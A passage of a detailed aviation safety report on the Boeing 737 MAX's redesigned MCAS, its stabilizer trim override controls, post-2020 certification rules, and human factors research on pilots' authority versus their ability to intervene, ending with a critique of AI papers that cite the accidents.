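The stabilizer would then stay where the pilots had put it, and the thumb switches would keep working. The captain would not have had to counter repeated MCAS commands, and he could have given the first officer an airplane that stayed in trim. Both pilots would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and the unreliable airspeed checklist.

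Boeing and the FAA tested that remaining workload with four airline crews in a simulator. The seven scenarios included a sensor reading 40 degrees too high and a vane that broke off just after the airplane reached the speed for raising the nose. Each crew flew at least four scenarios without being told which actions to take. Four crews are a small sample, but the result depended much less than before on how long each pilot held a switch.

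MCAS can still run on one sensor if the other sensor's electrical circuit fails, because the air data system recognizes the failed sensor's signal as invalid and the computers continue with the remaining one. The crew would learn of the failure when checking for stored cautions before descent. If the remaining sensor then gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could issue one false command of up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable, and its pilots found that they could control the airplane with the column, the thumb switches or both.

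### The column bypass

Pulling the column still does not stop MCAS while it is trimming nose-down. Two commenters asked Boeing to make the column cutout more like the one on earlier 737s. The FAA replied that the older cutout would prevent MCAS from working, and that the cutout is bypassed only during an MCAS command, which lasts about nine seconds at most.

Boeing also wrote a software copy of the column cutout, in case the physical switches fail. One of the two processors in each computer blocks a trim command that opposes the elevator's position by more than a few degrees. Like the switches, the software copy exempts nose-down MCAS trim.

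The exemption depends on the signal that opens the bypass, and one commenter asked what would happen if a hardware fault turned that signal on during a runaway. The FAA answered that this would take two faults at the same time. The new software sends the signal only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, and mechanics must check it every 6,000 flight hours.

Other commenters asked whether older 737s needed a similar redesign, since their Speed Trim also relies on one computer. The FAA saw no need, because the full-time column cutout on those airplanes "effectively" protects against false trim. On the MAX, Boeing had made that cutout inactive during MCAS commands, so the crew relies on the two computers to detect an error that an NG pilot could stop by pulling back on the column.

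### The cutout switches and the missing off switch

The FAA turned down many commenters' requests for the NG's separate cutout switches because it expected the new software to make them unnecessary. The FAA's advisory board added that separate switches "would serve no purpose with the current checklist procedures", in which crews always move both. The board also discouraged pilots from improvising with one switch, since the wrong choice could make the problem worse.

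The board's first argument is weak, because Boeing and the FAA were rewriting those checklists at the time and could have added a step for a single switch. The redesign is a better reason not to bring back the separate switches. On Flight 302, they would have let the crew isolate MCAS, but now the computers should do so within seconds. Separate switches would still be useful if a false automatic command got past every monitor, because a MAX crew would have to give up electric trim to stop it, as in 2019.

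Some commenters proposed a guarded switch for MCAS alone, with a light and an aural warning to show when the function was inoperative. The FAA answered that existing lights indicate when MCAS is disabled and that pilots can stop its commands with the runaway stabilizer procedure. A pilot who distrusts MCAS when the computers have detected no fault therefore has no switch that disables it and leaves the thumb switches working.

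Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also keep MCAS from operating. Two commenters asked for a procedure that involved extending the flaps. The FAA rejected it because an MCAS failure no longer required urgent action, and because extending flaps at high speed could damage them and make the airplane harder to control.

### Failures that still lead to the trim wheel

The new software guards against bad sensor data and false commands from the computers, but it cannot repair the trim motor or stop a fault in the wiring between the computers and the motor.

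| Failure | Response of the new software | Controls the crew would use |
|---|---|---|
| One angle-of-attack sensor gives a false reading | Disables MCAS and Speed Trim | Column and thumb switches |
| Both sensors give the same falsely high reading | Allows one MCAS command | Column, thumb switches or both |
| One computer sends false trim commands | Blocks them | Column and thumb switches |
| A fault outside the computers runs the motor | None | Column, thumb switches if they work, cutout switches, then the trim wheel |
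| The motor or its power supply fails | None | Column and trim wheel |

A short circuit could start a runaway if it joined a power wire to both the wire that arms the trim motor and one that controls its direction. According to the FAA, these wires were too close together to meet a 2007 rule that applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. Boeing reduced the risk by rerouting the arming wire in 12 places.

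If a runaway started outside the computers, the column cutout might stop it, depending on where the fault was. Otherwise, mistrim would build up until the crew cut the power. At 0.2 degrees per second, the stabilizer would be 1.5 units out of trim after seven and a half seconds. With that much mistrim at 340 knots, participants on Boeing's test rig needed both hands to turn the trim wheel.

The FAA's advisory board obtained Boeing data showing higher wheel forces, of more than 50 pounds in the airplane's normal and operational flight envelopes, but did not say how far out of trim the stabilizer was. The board later accepted a Boeing report concluding that pilots did not need exceptional strength.

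A failed trim motor is usually easier to manage than a runaway, because the airplane may be in trim when the motor stops. If it is, mistrim develops only as the crew changes speed and flap setting. Under the revised checklist for inoperative trim, which the FAA made mandatory, the crew slows down and both pilots may turn the trim wheel. If ice may be jamming the mechanism, they descend to warmer air and try again.

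That checklist also covers a wheel that will not move. In that case, the crew lands with less flap and at a higher speed than usual, expecting heavy elevator forces and a nose-down pitch when they reduce thrust just before touchdown. The runaway stabilizer checklist has no such advice, even though a runaway is more likely to leave a large mistrim.

### The 2020 runaway stabilizer procedure

Boeing rewrote the runaway stabilizer procedure for the return to service. It now applies when the stabilizer moves without a command "continuously or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions". The second part of that condition would cover the stop-and-start trimming that made MCAS hard to recognize as a runaway. The crew performs these steps from memory:

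1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle.
3. Control pitch with the column and airspeed with the thrust levers.
4. Use the thumb switches to reduce the force on the column.
5. If the runaway stopped when the autopilot disengaged, leave the autopilot and autothrottle off. The procedure ends here.
6. If it continues, move both stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT.
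7. If it still continues, grasp the trim wheel and hold it.

The pilots then trim by hand. According to a note, both pilots may turn the wheel, and slowing down can make it easier to turn. They are to plan ahead for trim changes and have the airplane in trim and configured for landing early on the final approach.

This order corrects two weaknesses in the 2018 instructions. Trimming with the thumb switches is now a memorized step before cutout, instead of an option in a note. The crew also has to manage thrust, which the Flight 302 crew left near the takeoff setting. But the procedure still lacks a statement that cutout disables the thumb switches and an instruction to keep trimming until the column feels light. A crew could press the switches for two seconds, as the captain first did on Flight 302, and still comply with the procedure.

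The airspeed note comes after the memorized steps, so a crew may not read it until the airplane is already fast. The unreliable airspeed checklist also keeps its flaps-up pitch and thrust settings, which err toward a higher speed. Three commenters, including British pilots and Ethiopian Airlines, wanted Boeing to combine the two checklists for failures that involve both. The FAA refused because each checklist has to work for every kind of failure. It had also tried these failures with several crews and concluded that the order of the checklists was not critical with the new MCAS.

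A US airline association and the Southwest pilots' union thought the procedure had too many memory items and suggested merging some. The FAA replied that this would leave the same number of actions and make pilots more likely to forget one.

Gripping the trim wheel remains the last memorized step. One commenter asked whether any single failure, or probable combination of failures, could force a crew to do this. The FAA said that no such failure would prevent a safe landing and called the step "yet another layer of protection". This reply does not quite answer the question, since a safe landing can depend on a pilot gripping the wheel.

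### Training and differences between countries

In 2019, after testing an early version of the software, the FAA board that sets pilot training requirements decided that ground training would be enough. Boeing then changed the software several times. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the final version with airline crews and concluded that MAX pilots also needed simulator training.

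On the ground, pilots study how the trim wheel works and how airspeed and air loads affect it. The FAA says that in the simulator they must handle a runaway that requires manual trim and practice each of Boeing's techniques for turning the wheel, including one for two pilots. They also experience MCAS during a stall or an approach to one, and a false angle-of-attack reading on takeoff.

The FAA's advisory board wanted trim training to go further, recommending special training for pilots of every 737 model and suggesting that it be considered for all airliners. The board saw signs in both accidents that the crews had not fully understood the trim system, and thought their airlines' training might be responsible. It also thought Boeing's earlier estimate of how often crews would mishandle a trim problem now seemed "optimistic".

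Some foreign regulators wanted to let pilots silence a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker, and Canada and the European Union eventually allowed this. The FAA tested it in 42 simulator runs and rejected it. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create new hazards that were hard to notice. Silencing the stick shaker would not change the trim controls, but it would remove a distraction that both accident crews faced while trying to trim.

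## Trim override in service and in the rules, 2021 to 2026

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with its cutout switches and trim wheels unchanged. Pilots have since raised concerns about both through NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation. Congress and the FAA changed the rules on safety assessments, including how manufacturers account for pilots' responses to a failure. In 2026 the FAA certified two more MAX models.

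### Two reports from pilots

While discussing MCAS during a night cruise in January 2024, the crew of a MAX 8 noticed that the stabilizer trim cutout switches had no backlighting. The captain reported that pilots could not see the switches without the overhead light, which would be off during takeoff and landing. A crew with a runaway stabilizer might then struggle to find them in time. In March, NASA forwarded the report to Boeing and the FAA in the Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B737 MAX 8 Stab Trim Cutout Switch Lighting Concerns* (2024).

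With the flaps extended for takeoff, automatic trim runs at 0.27 degrees per second, so a five-second delay in finding the cutout switches could add about 1.35 degrees of mistrim, or 20 turns of the trim wheel. During that time, the column cutout might stop the runaway, and a pilot could use the thumb switches or grip the trim wheel. The captain of Lion Air 043 found the cutout switches on a night flight, though he had a third pilot in the cockpit.

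In January 2026, another captain noticed that the fold-out handles on the two trim wheels were lined up. The captain said mechanics should install them offset to give the pilots the most leverage. The captain had seen the same mistake several times in recent years, on old and new airplanes, and suspected the airline's maintenance procedures were the cause. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B737 Maintenance Procedure Concern* (2026) identifies the airplane only as a 737, so it may not have been a MAX.

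If the handles are mistakenly lined up, two pilots cranking together reach the weakest part of the turn at the same moment. This would reduce the benefit of having both pilots turn the wheel, which the 2020 runaway stabilizer procedure allows. The wheel is no harder for one pilot to turn, because each handle is still the same distance from the axle. The mistake therefore does not undermine EASA's strength standard for the MAX, which assumed a single pilot.

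NASA warned in both alerts that it could not assess the accuracy or seriousness of the reports. Pilots file them voluntarily, so the number of reports is not a measure of how common a problem is. One pilot can also file several, and the captain who noticed the handles had filed one every time. The reports are most useful for identifying things that others can check, such as whether a switch is lit. Neither captain was dealing with a trim failure, so the reports don't show how well these controls work during one.

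### The 2020 certification act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to complete safety assessments of flight control systems on new and derivative designs, taking into account "realistic pilot responses to flight deck alerts", according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the FAA must also review and update its requirements and guidance on human factors in the cockpit.

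The requirement for realistic responses addresses the main gap in Boeing's analysis of MCAS. Under the act, Boeing would have had to consider the warnings that its simulator tests left out, even though the MAX was a derivative of an older airplane.

The act would probably have exposed the problem if Boeing had tested ordinary airline crews with all the warnings active. But Boeing already believed its assumptions were realistic, and FAA guidance supported them. Without a reliable way to find out how pilots will respond, a manufacturer could make the same mistake again.

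The FAA began work on this soon after the act passed. In a February 2021 presentation, the FAA (2021) listed a planned literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts, and research on training and procedures that could reduce wrong or slow responses. The Department of Transportation later reported that the FAA had completed a preliminary review of its human factors rules, guidance and assumptions about how pilots respond, to decide which changes to make first.

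### The 2024 system safety rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on September 26, 2024, grew out of industry working groups that began in the 1990s. The last of them finished in May 2010, two years before Boeing applied to certify the MAX. The groups were mainly concerned with latent failures, which stay hidden until another failure makes them dangerous. The rule applies to manufacturers seeking certification, so it does not require them to reassess airplanes already in service.

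The FAA defined the severity ratings in a new section of its regulations, 25.4. A "major" failure may significantly increase the crew's workload. A "hazardous" one may overload the pilots so much that they "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely". A "catastrophic" one would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.

Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, wanted the definitions to include how hard a pilot must work to keep control. It proposed "considerable pilot compensation" for a major failure and "intense pilot compensation" for a hazardous one. The FAA declined because its definitions already covered workload and matched the European ones.

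The table summarizes the requirements most relevant to MCAS and considers whether each would have stopped the original design.

| Requirement | Effect on the original MAX |
|---|---|
| 25.1309(b)(1): a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure | Would have ruled out MCAS with one sensor, but only if Boeing had rated a false command catastrophic |
| 25.1309(b)(2) and (3): a hazardous failure must be extremely remote, and a major one remote | Little change at Boeing's "major" rating |
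| 25.1309(b)(5): limits on catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight | None, because one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS |
| 25.1309(c): the airplane must give pilots the information to correct unsafe conditions "in a timely manner", and its design must minimize crew errors | Might have led to a warning that MCAS had failed |
| 25.671(c): the airplane must be capable of safe flight and landing after any single failure, other than jams, which have their own test | Depends on what the manufacturer assumes pilots will do |
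| 25.671(e): the airplane must indicate when the primary control is near the limit of its authority | Probably little, since the FAA accepts control forces as an indication |

Most of these cases depend on the severity rating. If Boeing had rated a false MCAS command catastrophic, the rule would have barred a design in which one sensor could cause it, however reliable the sensor. With a "major" rating, a sensor that failed once in 100,000 hours would have been acceptable. Boeing chose "major" because it assumed pilots would trim all the way back to neutral. The regulation does not specify how to test such an assumption.

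An FAA specialist could at least have used the definition of "hazardous" as a reason to object. The first officer of Lion Air 610 pressed the thumb switches for only a second or two at a time, which fits the case of a pilot who does not complete a task under heavy workload. But the specialist would have needed evidence of this behavior before the crash, and Boeing's simulator tests were too simple to provide it.

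The FAA also kept an older sentence in 25.671(c), which requires that "probable malfunctions" have only minor effects and that pilots can readily counteract them. Section 25.4 defines a probable failure as one expected to occur at least once in the life of each airplane. At Peter Lemme's rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, the sensor feeding MCAS would fail an average of 0.6 times on an airplane that flew 60,000 hours, which is close to the threshold of one. If false MCAS commands had counted as probable, Boeing's own rating of them as "major" would have meant that the design did not comply.

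The FAA weakened the wording that applies to the trim wheel by moving the phrase "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength" from 25.671(c) to an advisory circular, which gives guidance on complying with the rule. Gulfstream, a business jet manufacturer, had asked the FAA to keep the phrase in the rule. The FAA considers it unnecessary there because the circular includes it in the definition of continued safe flight and landing. The expected standard is therefore the same, but for a new airplane with a hand-cranked wheel, the limit on strength would come from guidance rather than the rule.

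Another advisory circular issued with the rule covers the assumptions in safety assessments. The FAA wrote the circular in response to a 2014 NTSB recommendation that manufacturers fully identify and justify their assumptions for designs with new technology. Boeing would have struggled to justify its assumption about repeated MCAS commands. However, its engineers did not consider MCAS new, so they might not have thought the recommendation applied.

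### The NTSB's 2019 recommendations

The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the 2024 rule addresses. They date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, so the list includes none of the seven that the NTSB made after the MAX accidents. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019), Sumwalt told a Senate committee that the board was concerned because the FAA was still using the same process to certify other airplanes.

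The FAA has done the most to address the NTSB's recommendation about the MAX. Before the airplane returned to service, regulators tested sensor failures with airline crews and required changes to the software, procedures and training. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to reassess other airliners, but the 2024 rule does not require this for models the FAA has already certified.

The board also asked for validated methods of predicting pilots' responses, and then for regulations and guidance requiring manufacturers to use them. The FAA's literature review and preliminary review of its assumptions are early steps toward this, but they do not amount to a validated method. They also do not show whether the NTSB has closed any of the seven recommendations.

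A law that Congress passed in December 2022 partly addresses two other recommendations, which concern cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the law bars the agency from certifying an airliner design without a crew alerting system that has certain functions, if the manufacturer applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020. In December 2022, Congress also waived a deadline that would have imposed a new alerting standard on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. In return, it required the whole MAX fleet to have the safety enhancements Boeing had planned for the MAX 10.

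### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest model, on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) required updates to the airplane's flight control software and crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It said these changes addressed the 2020 act and NTSB recommendations, but did not specify which recommendations. Ryan (2026) reported in AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* that the certification program also included human factors reviews.

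The MAX 10, the largest model, followed on October 20. Ryan (2026) describes it in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* as the first commercial aircraft certified under the act's full requirements for safety assessments and human factors evaluations.

The certification announcements mention no change to the column bypass, thumb switches, cutout switches or trim wheel on either model. The FAA did not explain what had changed in the MAX 7's flight control software, so the logic for automatic trim may differ. On the published evidence, though, pilots of both models can stop or reverse the stabilizer in the same ways as pilots of the redesigned MAX 8.

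The MAX 10 makes it less likely that pilots will have to override the trim because of a bad sensor. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each angle-of-attack sensor behaves as expected. For example, the sensor's vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the airplane lifts off, then settle near zero as speed builds. When a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots which side is faulty.

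The monitors should detect the sensor faults in both accidents. Lion Air's sensor read 21 degrees too high, so it would not have settled near zero after takeoff. The sensor on Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, and another monitor detects a sudden high reading combined with a loss of current to the vane's heater, which can follow a bird strike. However, the stick shaker began at liftoff on the Lion Air flights, so a monitor that activates only after the airplane gains speed might not have prevented the first few seconds of false warnings.

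Boeing also searched several million 737 NG and MAX flight records for sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught all of them. This evidence is useful, but Boeing did not publish the number of failures, report how often the monitors would have rejected a good sensor, or explain what MCAS does after a monitor rejects a sensor. Under the 2020 software, MCAS could continue on a single sensor if the other sensor's signal was invalid. If that logic still applies and the new monitors mark more signals as invalid, MCAS could run on one sensor more often. The monitors would still be checking the remaining sensor.

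### Silencing a false stall warning

The MAX 10 also has a switch that pilots can pull to turn off the stick shaker. The switch overrides a warning and does not affect the stabilizer, but it would spare the crew a distraction while they trim. According to Boeing, Canada's regulator required the switch as part of its support for the MAX's return to service.

In 2020 the FAA refused to let pilots silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, partly because they might pull the wrong one. A dedicated switch largely removes that risk. US law now requires a way to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, along with the improved angle-of-attack system or equivalent enhancements. The FAA set out the deadlines, which run from the certification of the MAX 10. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the enhancements to receive its first airworthiness certificate. From October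 2029, no MAX may operate without them.

Pilots must be sure that a stall warning is false before they use the switch, because it would also turn off a real one. Boeing describes the switch as a backup for faults that the new monitors miss. For such a fault, there may be no "AOA FAIL" message to confirm that the warning is false, and the crew would have to compare the two pilots' displays with the standby instruments while the column shakes.

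Shutting off the overspeed alert could also be a mistake during a trim failure. On Flight 302, the stick shaker was false but the overspeed warning was correct. A crew that silenced both would have lost a reminder to slow down, when the plane's speed was making the trim wheel harder to turn.

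## How researchers explain command without the ability to intervene

US rule 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an airplane's operation and the final authority over it. The pilot therefore has the right to override an automatic function such as MCAS, but that right is of little use if the trim wheel will not turn. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, explain this problem by distinguishing the right to intervene from the means to do so.

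### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Four terms have fairly narrow meanings in this research:

- **Authority** is what a person or machine may do. Designers usually set it in advance.
- **Ability** is having the means to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out. It includes skill, but also time, tools and help from other people.
- **Control** is enough influence over a situation to bring it to a preferred state or keep it there.
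- **Responsibility** is the duty to deal with a task, and afterward the accountability for how it turned out.

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as influence above a threshold. If something else influences the situation too strongly, a person may still have influence but no longer has control.

On Lion Air 610, both pilots influenced the stabilizer with the thumb switches, but only the captain had control. The first officer had the same authority and equipment but lacked the captain's several minutes of practice countering the fault.

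*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on the design of AI systems, adopts a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others about how these quantities should relate:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be held responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or given authority over more than they have the ability to handle. The researchers put ability, authority and responsibility in order, but offer no common unit for measuring them. According to *Meaningful human control*, giving people final authority is not enough if the designers have not made sure that they can use it. Only people can bear responsibility, so it has to be traceable to a person, who may be an engineer, a manager or an operator.

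A crew's ability to intervene can also change during a flight. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the crew lost every means of trimming the airplane within two minutes of the first MCAS command, while the captain's authority and responsibility stayed the same.

A critic could answer that the crew partly caused this loss themselves. Flemisch and colleagues discuss a similar argument from the philosophy of free will. A drunk driver may be physically unable to avoid a collision but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, the Ethiopian crew would be responsible for the heavy trim wheel because they left the thrust high and trimmed too briefly.

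The comparison with a drunk driver is weak because the driver knows what alcohol does, while the FAA's emergency directive had not told the crew what could make the trim wheel hard to turn. The comparison fits the thrust setting better, since the crew departed from a memorized procedure. The argument also applies to Boeing, which had years to compare the authority it gave MCAS with the ability of ordinary crews.

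### The double bind and the moral crumple zone

The mismatch between responsibility and authority was already a concern in the 1980s, when engineers were building programs that recommended solutions to a user. In 1985 David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, asked whether users could override such programs in practice. The user is responsible for the outcome, but can only accept or reject the program's answer. If a mistaken rejection would have very serious consequences, the user may never reject anything. Another user may find reasons to distrust the program and reject everything. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". He contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, who normally takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

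The parallel with Woods's user is loose, because MCAS did not recommend anything to the pilots. It fits the stabilizer trim cutout switches best, since a MAX crew could either keep both electric trim and MCAS or give up both. The Ethiopian crew tried each option in turn. The thumb switches gave the pilot another option, which Woods's user lacked, but only if the pilot held them long enough.

Woods also asked how people would keep the skills they need when automation fails. The 737 pilot who had used manual trim only once in a simulator is a small example of that problem.

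*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. Elish notes that US courts have consistently upheld the pilot's final authority and the liability that goes with it, although software and its designers now share control of the airplane.

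She traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Boeing's safety case for MCAS was similar, because it rated a false command "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly and trim fully. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes more generally how designers often keep a person in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to cope with them.

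The MAX accidents fit Elish's account only in part. Ethiopian investigators put no blame on their crew, while American and French investigators wanted the crew's actions included. Elish allows that a gross product defect can keep blame away from operators, as it did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. She also accepts that operators' actions made the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant worse, so her argument is compatible with the American criticism of the Ethiopian crew. It is a reason to keep investigating after finding operator errors.

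### Testing each way to intervene

Whether a pilot can override a function depends on the details of each control. The table lists five questions about the original MAX during a false MCAS command.

| Way to intervene | Does the pilot know it is needed? | Can the pilot use it in time? | Does it stop only the faulty function? | Does it leave power to repair the mistrim? | Does its effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
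| Pull the column | Yes, the nose drops | Yes | Does not stop MCAS | Yes, the thumb switches still work | Only while the pilot pulls, and less as mistrim grows |
| Column cutout | No knowledge needed | MCAS bypasses it | Does not stop MCAS | Yes | No effect on MCAS |
| Thumb switches | The heavy column suggests it, but not how long to press | Yes | Yes, they interrupt automatic trim | Yes, they make the repair | No, MCAS could return after five seconds |
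| Stabilizer trim cutout switches | Only after recognizing a runaway | Used after 38 seconds on Flight 302, never on Flight 610 | No, the thumb switches stop too | No | Yes, until the crew restores power |
| Crank the trim wheel | After cutout, yes | Often not, at about 15 turns per degree | Does not stop MCAS | Only the pilots' arms | Yes, if the motor is off |
| Grip the trim wheel | Only if the pilot notices abnormal movement | Yes, with a hand free | No, it holds the stabilizer against all trim | Yes, but not while gripping | Only while the pilot holds on |

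No single control is satisfactory on all five questions. The thumb switches and the stabilizer trim cutout switches do better as a pair, because the thumb switches can remove the mistrim and the cutout switches can then keep MCAS from bringing it back. Much of the crew's ability to intervene therefore depended on using them in that order, which the 2018 directive had left optional.

On the 737 NG, the AUTOPILOT cutout switch would have met the last three conditions in the table for a false automatic command, but pilots had no procedure that called for using it alone.

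The most basic obstacle in 2018 was a lack of knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a cockpit should convey about automatic flight, including the automation's state and current target, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. The Lion Air crews had almost none of this information about MCAS.

### Arguments against a stronger override

A control that always overrides the automation can also disable a protection that people need. At Three Mile Island, a jammed valve was draining the cooling water, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water. Elish points out that the information in the control room was misleading. The operators mistakenly shut off auxiliary pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

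The 2009 crash of Air France 447, which she also describes, is a more complicated example. The Airbus A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling the airplane, but they turned off that protection when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and made the data unreliable. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. In this case, it was dangerous both to give a pilot unrestricted authority and to have a protection that depended on a few sensors. Unlike the original MCAS, the Airbus computers at least stopped acting on data they detected was bad.

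This objection is a good reason to keep letting MCAS bypass the column cutout, since a pilot approaching a stall is already pulling back on the column, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a separate off switch. Crews of the redesigned MAX can finish a flight normally after the software disables MCAS, so switching it off by mistake would probably not cause an emergency.

The FAA and the consultant Doug Moss argued that additional switches on the cutout panel would bring their own risks. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarizes a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which partly supports them. Crews could find it burdensome to manage automation settings as events unfolded, and could be unsure which system had authority over what. But the researchers also found that automation could constrain, counteract or overrule a crew's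 attempts to recover, and that crews often had to reconfigure it to resolve a problem. To do that, a crew needs some way to separate one function from another. Woods does not say how many events support each finding, so his summary cannot be used to determine how many switches are too many.

Lion Air Flight 043 is the strongest factual objection to the idea that MAX pilots lacked the ability to intervene. Its crew landed safely, so the controls could be sufficient. But the ability to intervene also depends on who is available to help, and this crew had a third pilot, while the aircraft has to be certified for a crew of two.

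### Limiting the automation in advance

Designers can close the gap between pilots' authority and their ability to intervene by giving them better controls and training, or by limiting what the automation may do until the pilot's simplest response is enough. Boeing and the FAA mostly chose to limit the automation. The new limits on MCAS work even if neither pilot notices the fault, so they avoid the questions about knowledge and timing in the table.

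Limiting a function in software can make it too weak for its purpose, which is why Boeing raised the original limit on MCAS during development. Software limits also cannot stop a fault outside the computers, so pilots still need ways to intervene.

A designer also has to decide when the automation may act. In *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020), Bergstra and Burgess argue that telling MCAS to "use both sensors" is incomplete until someone decides whether it is worse for the system to miss a real stall risk or to activate without one. MCAS should act when either sensor reads high if it has to prevent stalls, but only when both do if it just adjusts the feel of the column.

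To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that on any flight each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high and the same chance of missing a real high angle, and that the sensors fail independently.

| MCAS acts when | Chance of a false activation | Chance of missing a real high angle |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor used reads high | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Either of two sensors reads high | About 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
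| Both of two sensors read high | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 50,000 |
| At least two of three sensors read high | About 3 in 10 billion | About 3 in 10 billion |

The real benefit would be smaller, because one maintenance error or icing encounter can affect several sensors. The redesigned MAX comes closest to requiring both sensors, which makes sense for a function the airplane can lose without an emergency. Bergstra and Burgess preferred three sensors, partly because they expected this to make pilots less likely to need the trim wheel after a sensor failure. That reason is much weaker now, because the redesigned software leaves the thumb switches working when it turns MCAS off.

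### Papers on software and AI

Bergstra and Burgess use promise theory, which describes a system as a set of independent agents, human or mechanical, and the behavior each one offers or accepts. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2019) distinguishes a fault, in which a component fails to keep its promise, from a flaw, in which the promise itself is unsuitable. MCAS may have done exactly what Boeing specified and still have been flawed. The paper describes the accidents as an interaction between features that each had some justification, such as the single sensor, the lost column response and the heavy trim wheel. In the 2020 sequel, Bergstra and Burgess use public information to suggest four possible flaws in Boeing's software process, including a questionable safety classification and interventions that overshot. Official findings on the "major" rating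 and on repeated commands have since supported both of these possibilities.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the MAX to argue that AI companies may drift toward failure while following their own safety processes. They write that the pilots on both accident flights "were unable to override the system before impact". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the captain of Flight 610 interrupted most of the MCAS commands he faced, and the Ethiopian crew's cutout blocked one completely. Neither crew managed both to restore trim and to keep MCAS from activating again, which is probably what the sentence should say. Their case study also leaves out Flight 043. The error barely weakens their argument about organizations, but it could lead a reader to think that the MAX had no override.

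Other papers on AI make similar claims. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) describes MCAS as able to activate repeatedly "without human override", which is true only in the sense that MCAS did not need the pilots' consent. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) more accurately describes automation that kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' efforts. It concludes that systems must always allow a user to override them, a requirement the original MAX nominally met with its cutout switches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead concludes that a safety decision should never rest on one unvalidated source of data. Following that rule would have prevented both accidents, but it would not protect a crew from a computer that malfunctions despite good data, as in the processor and memory faults that Boeing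 simulated during the redesign.
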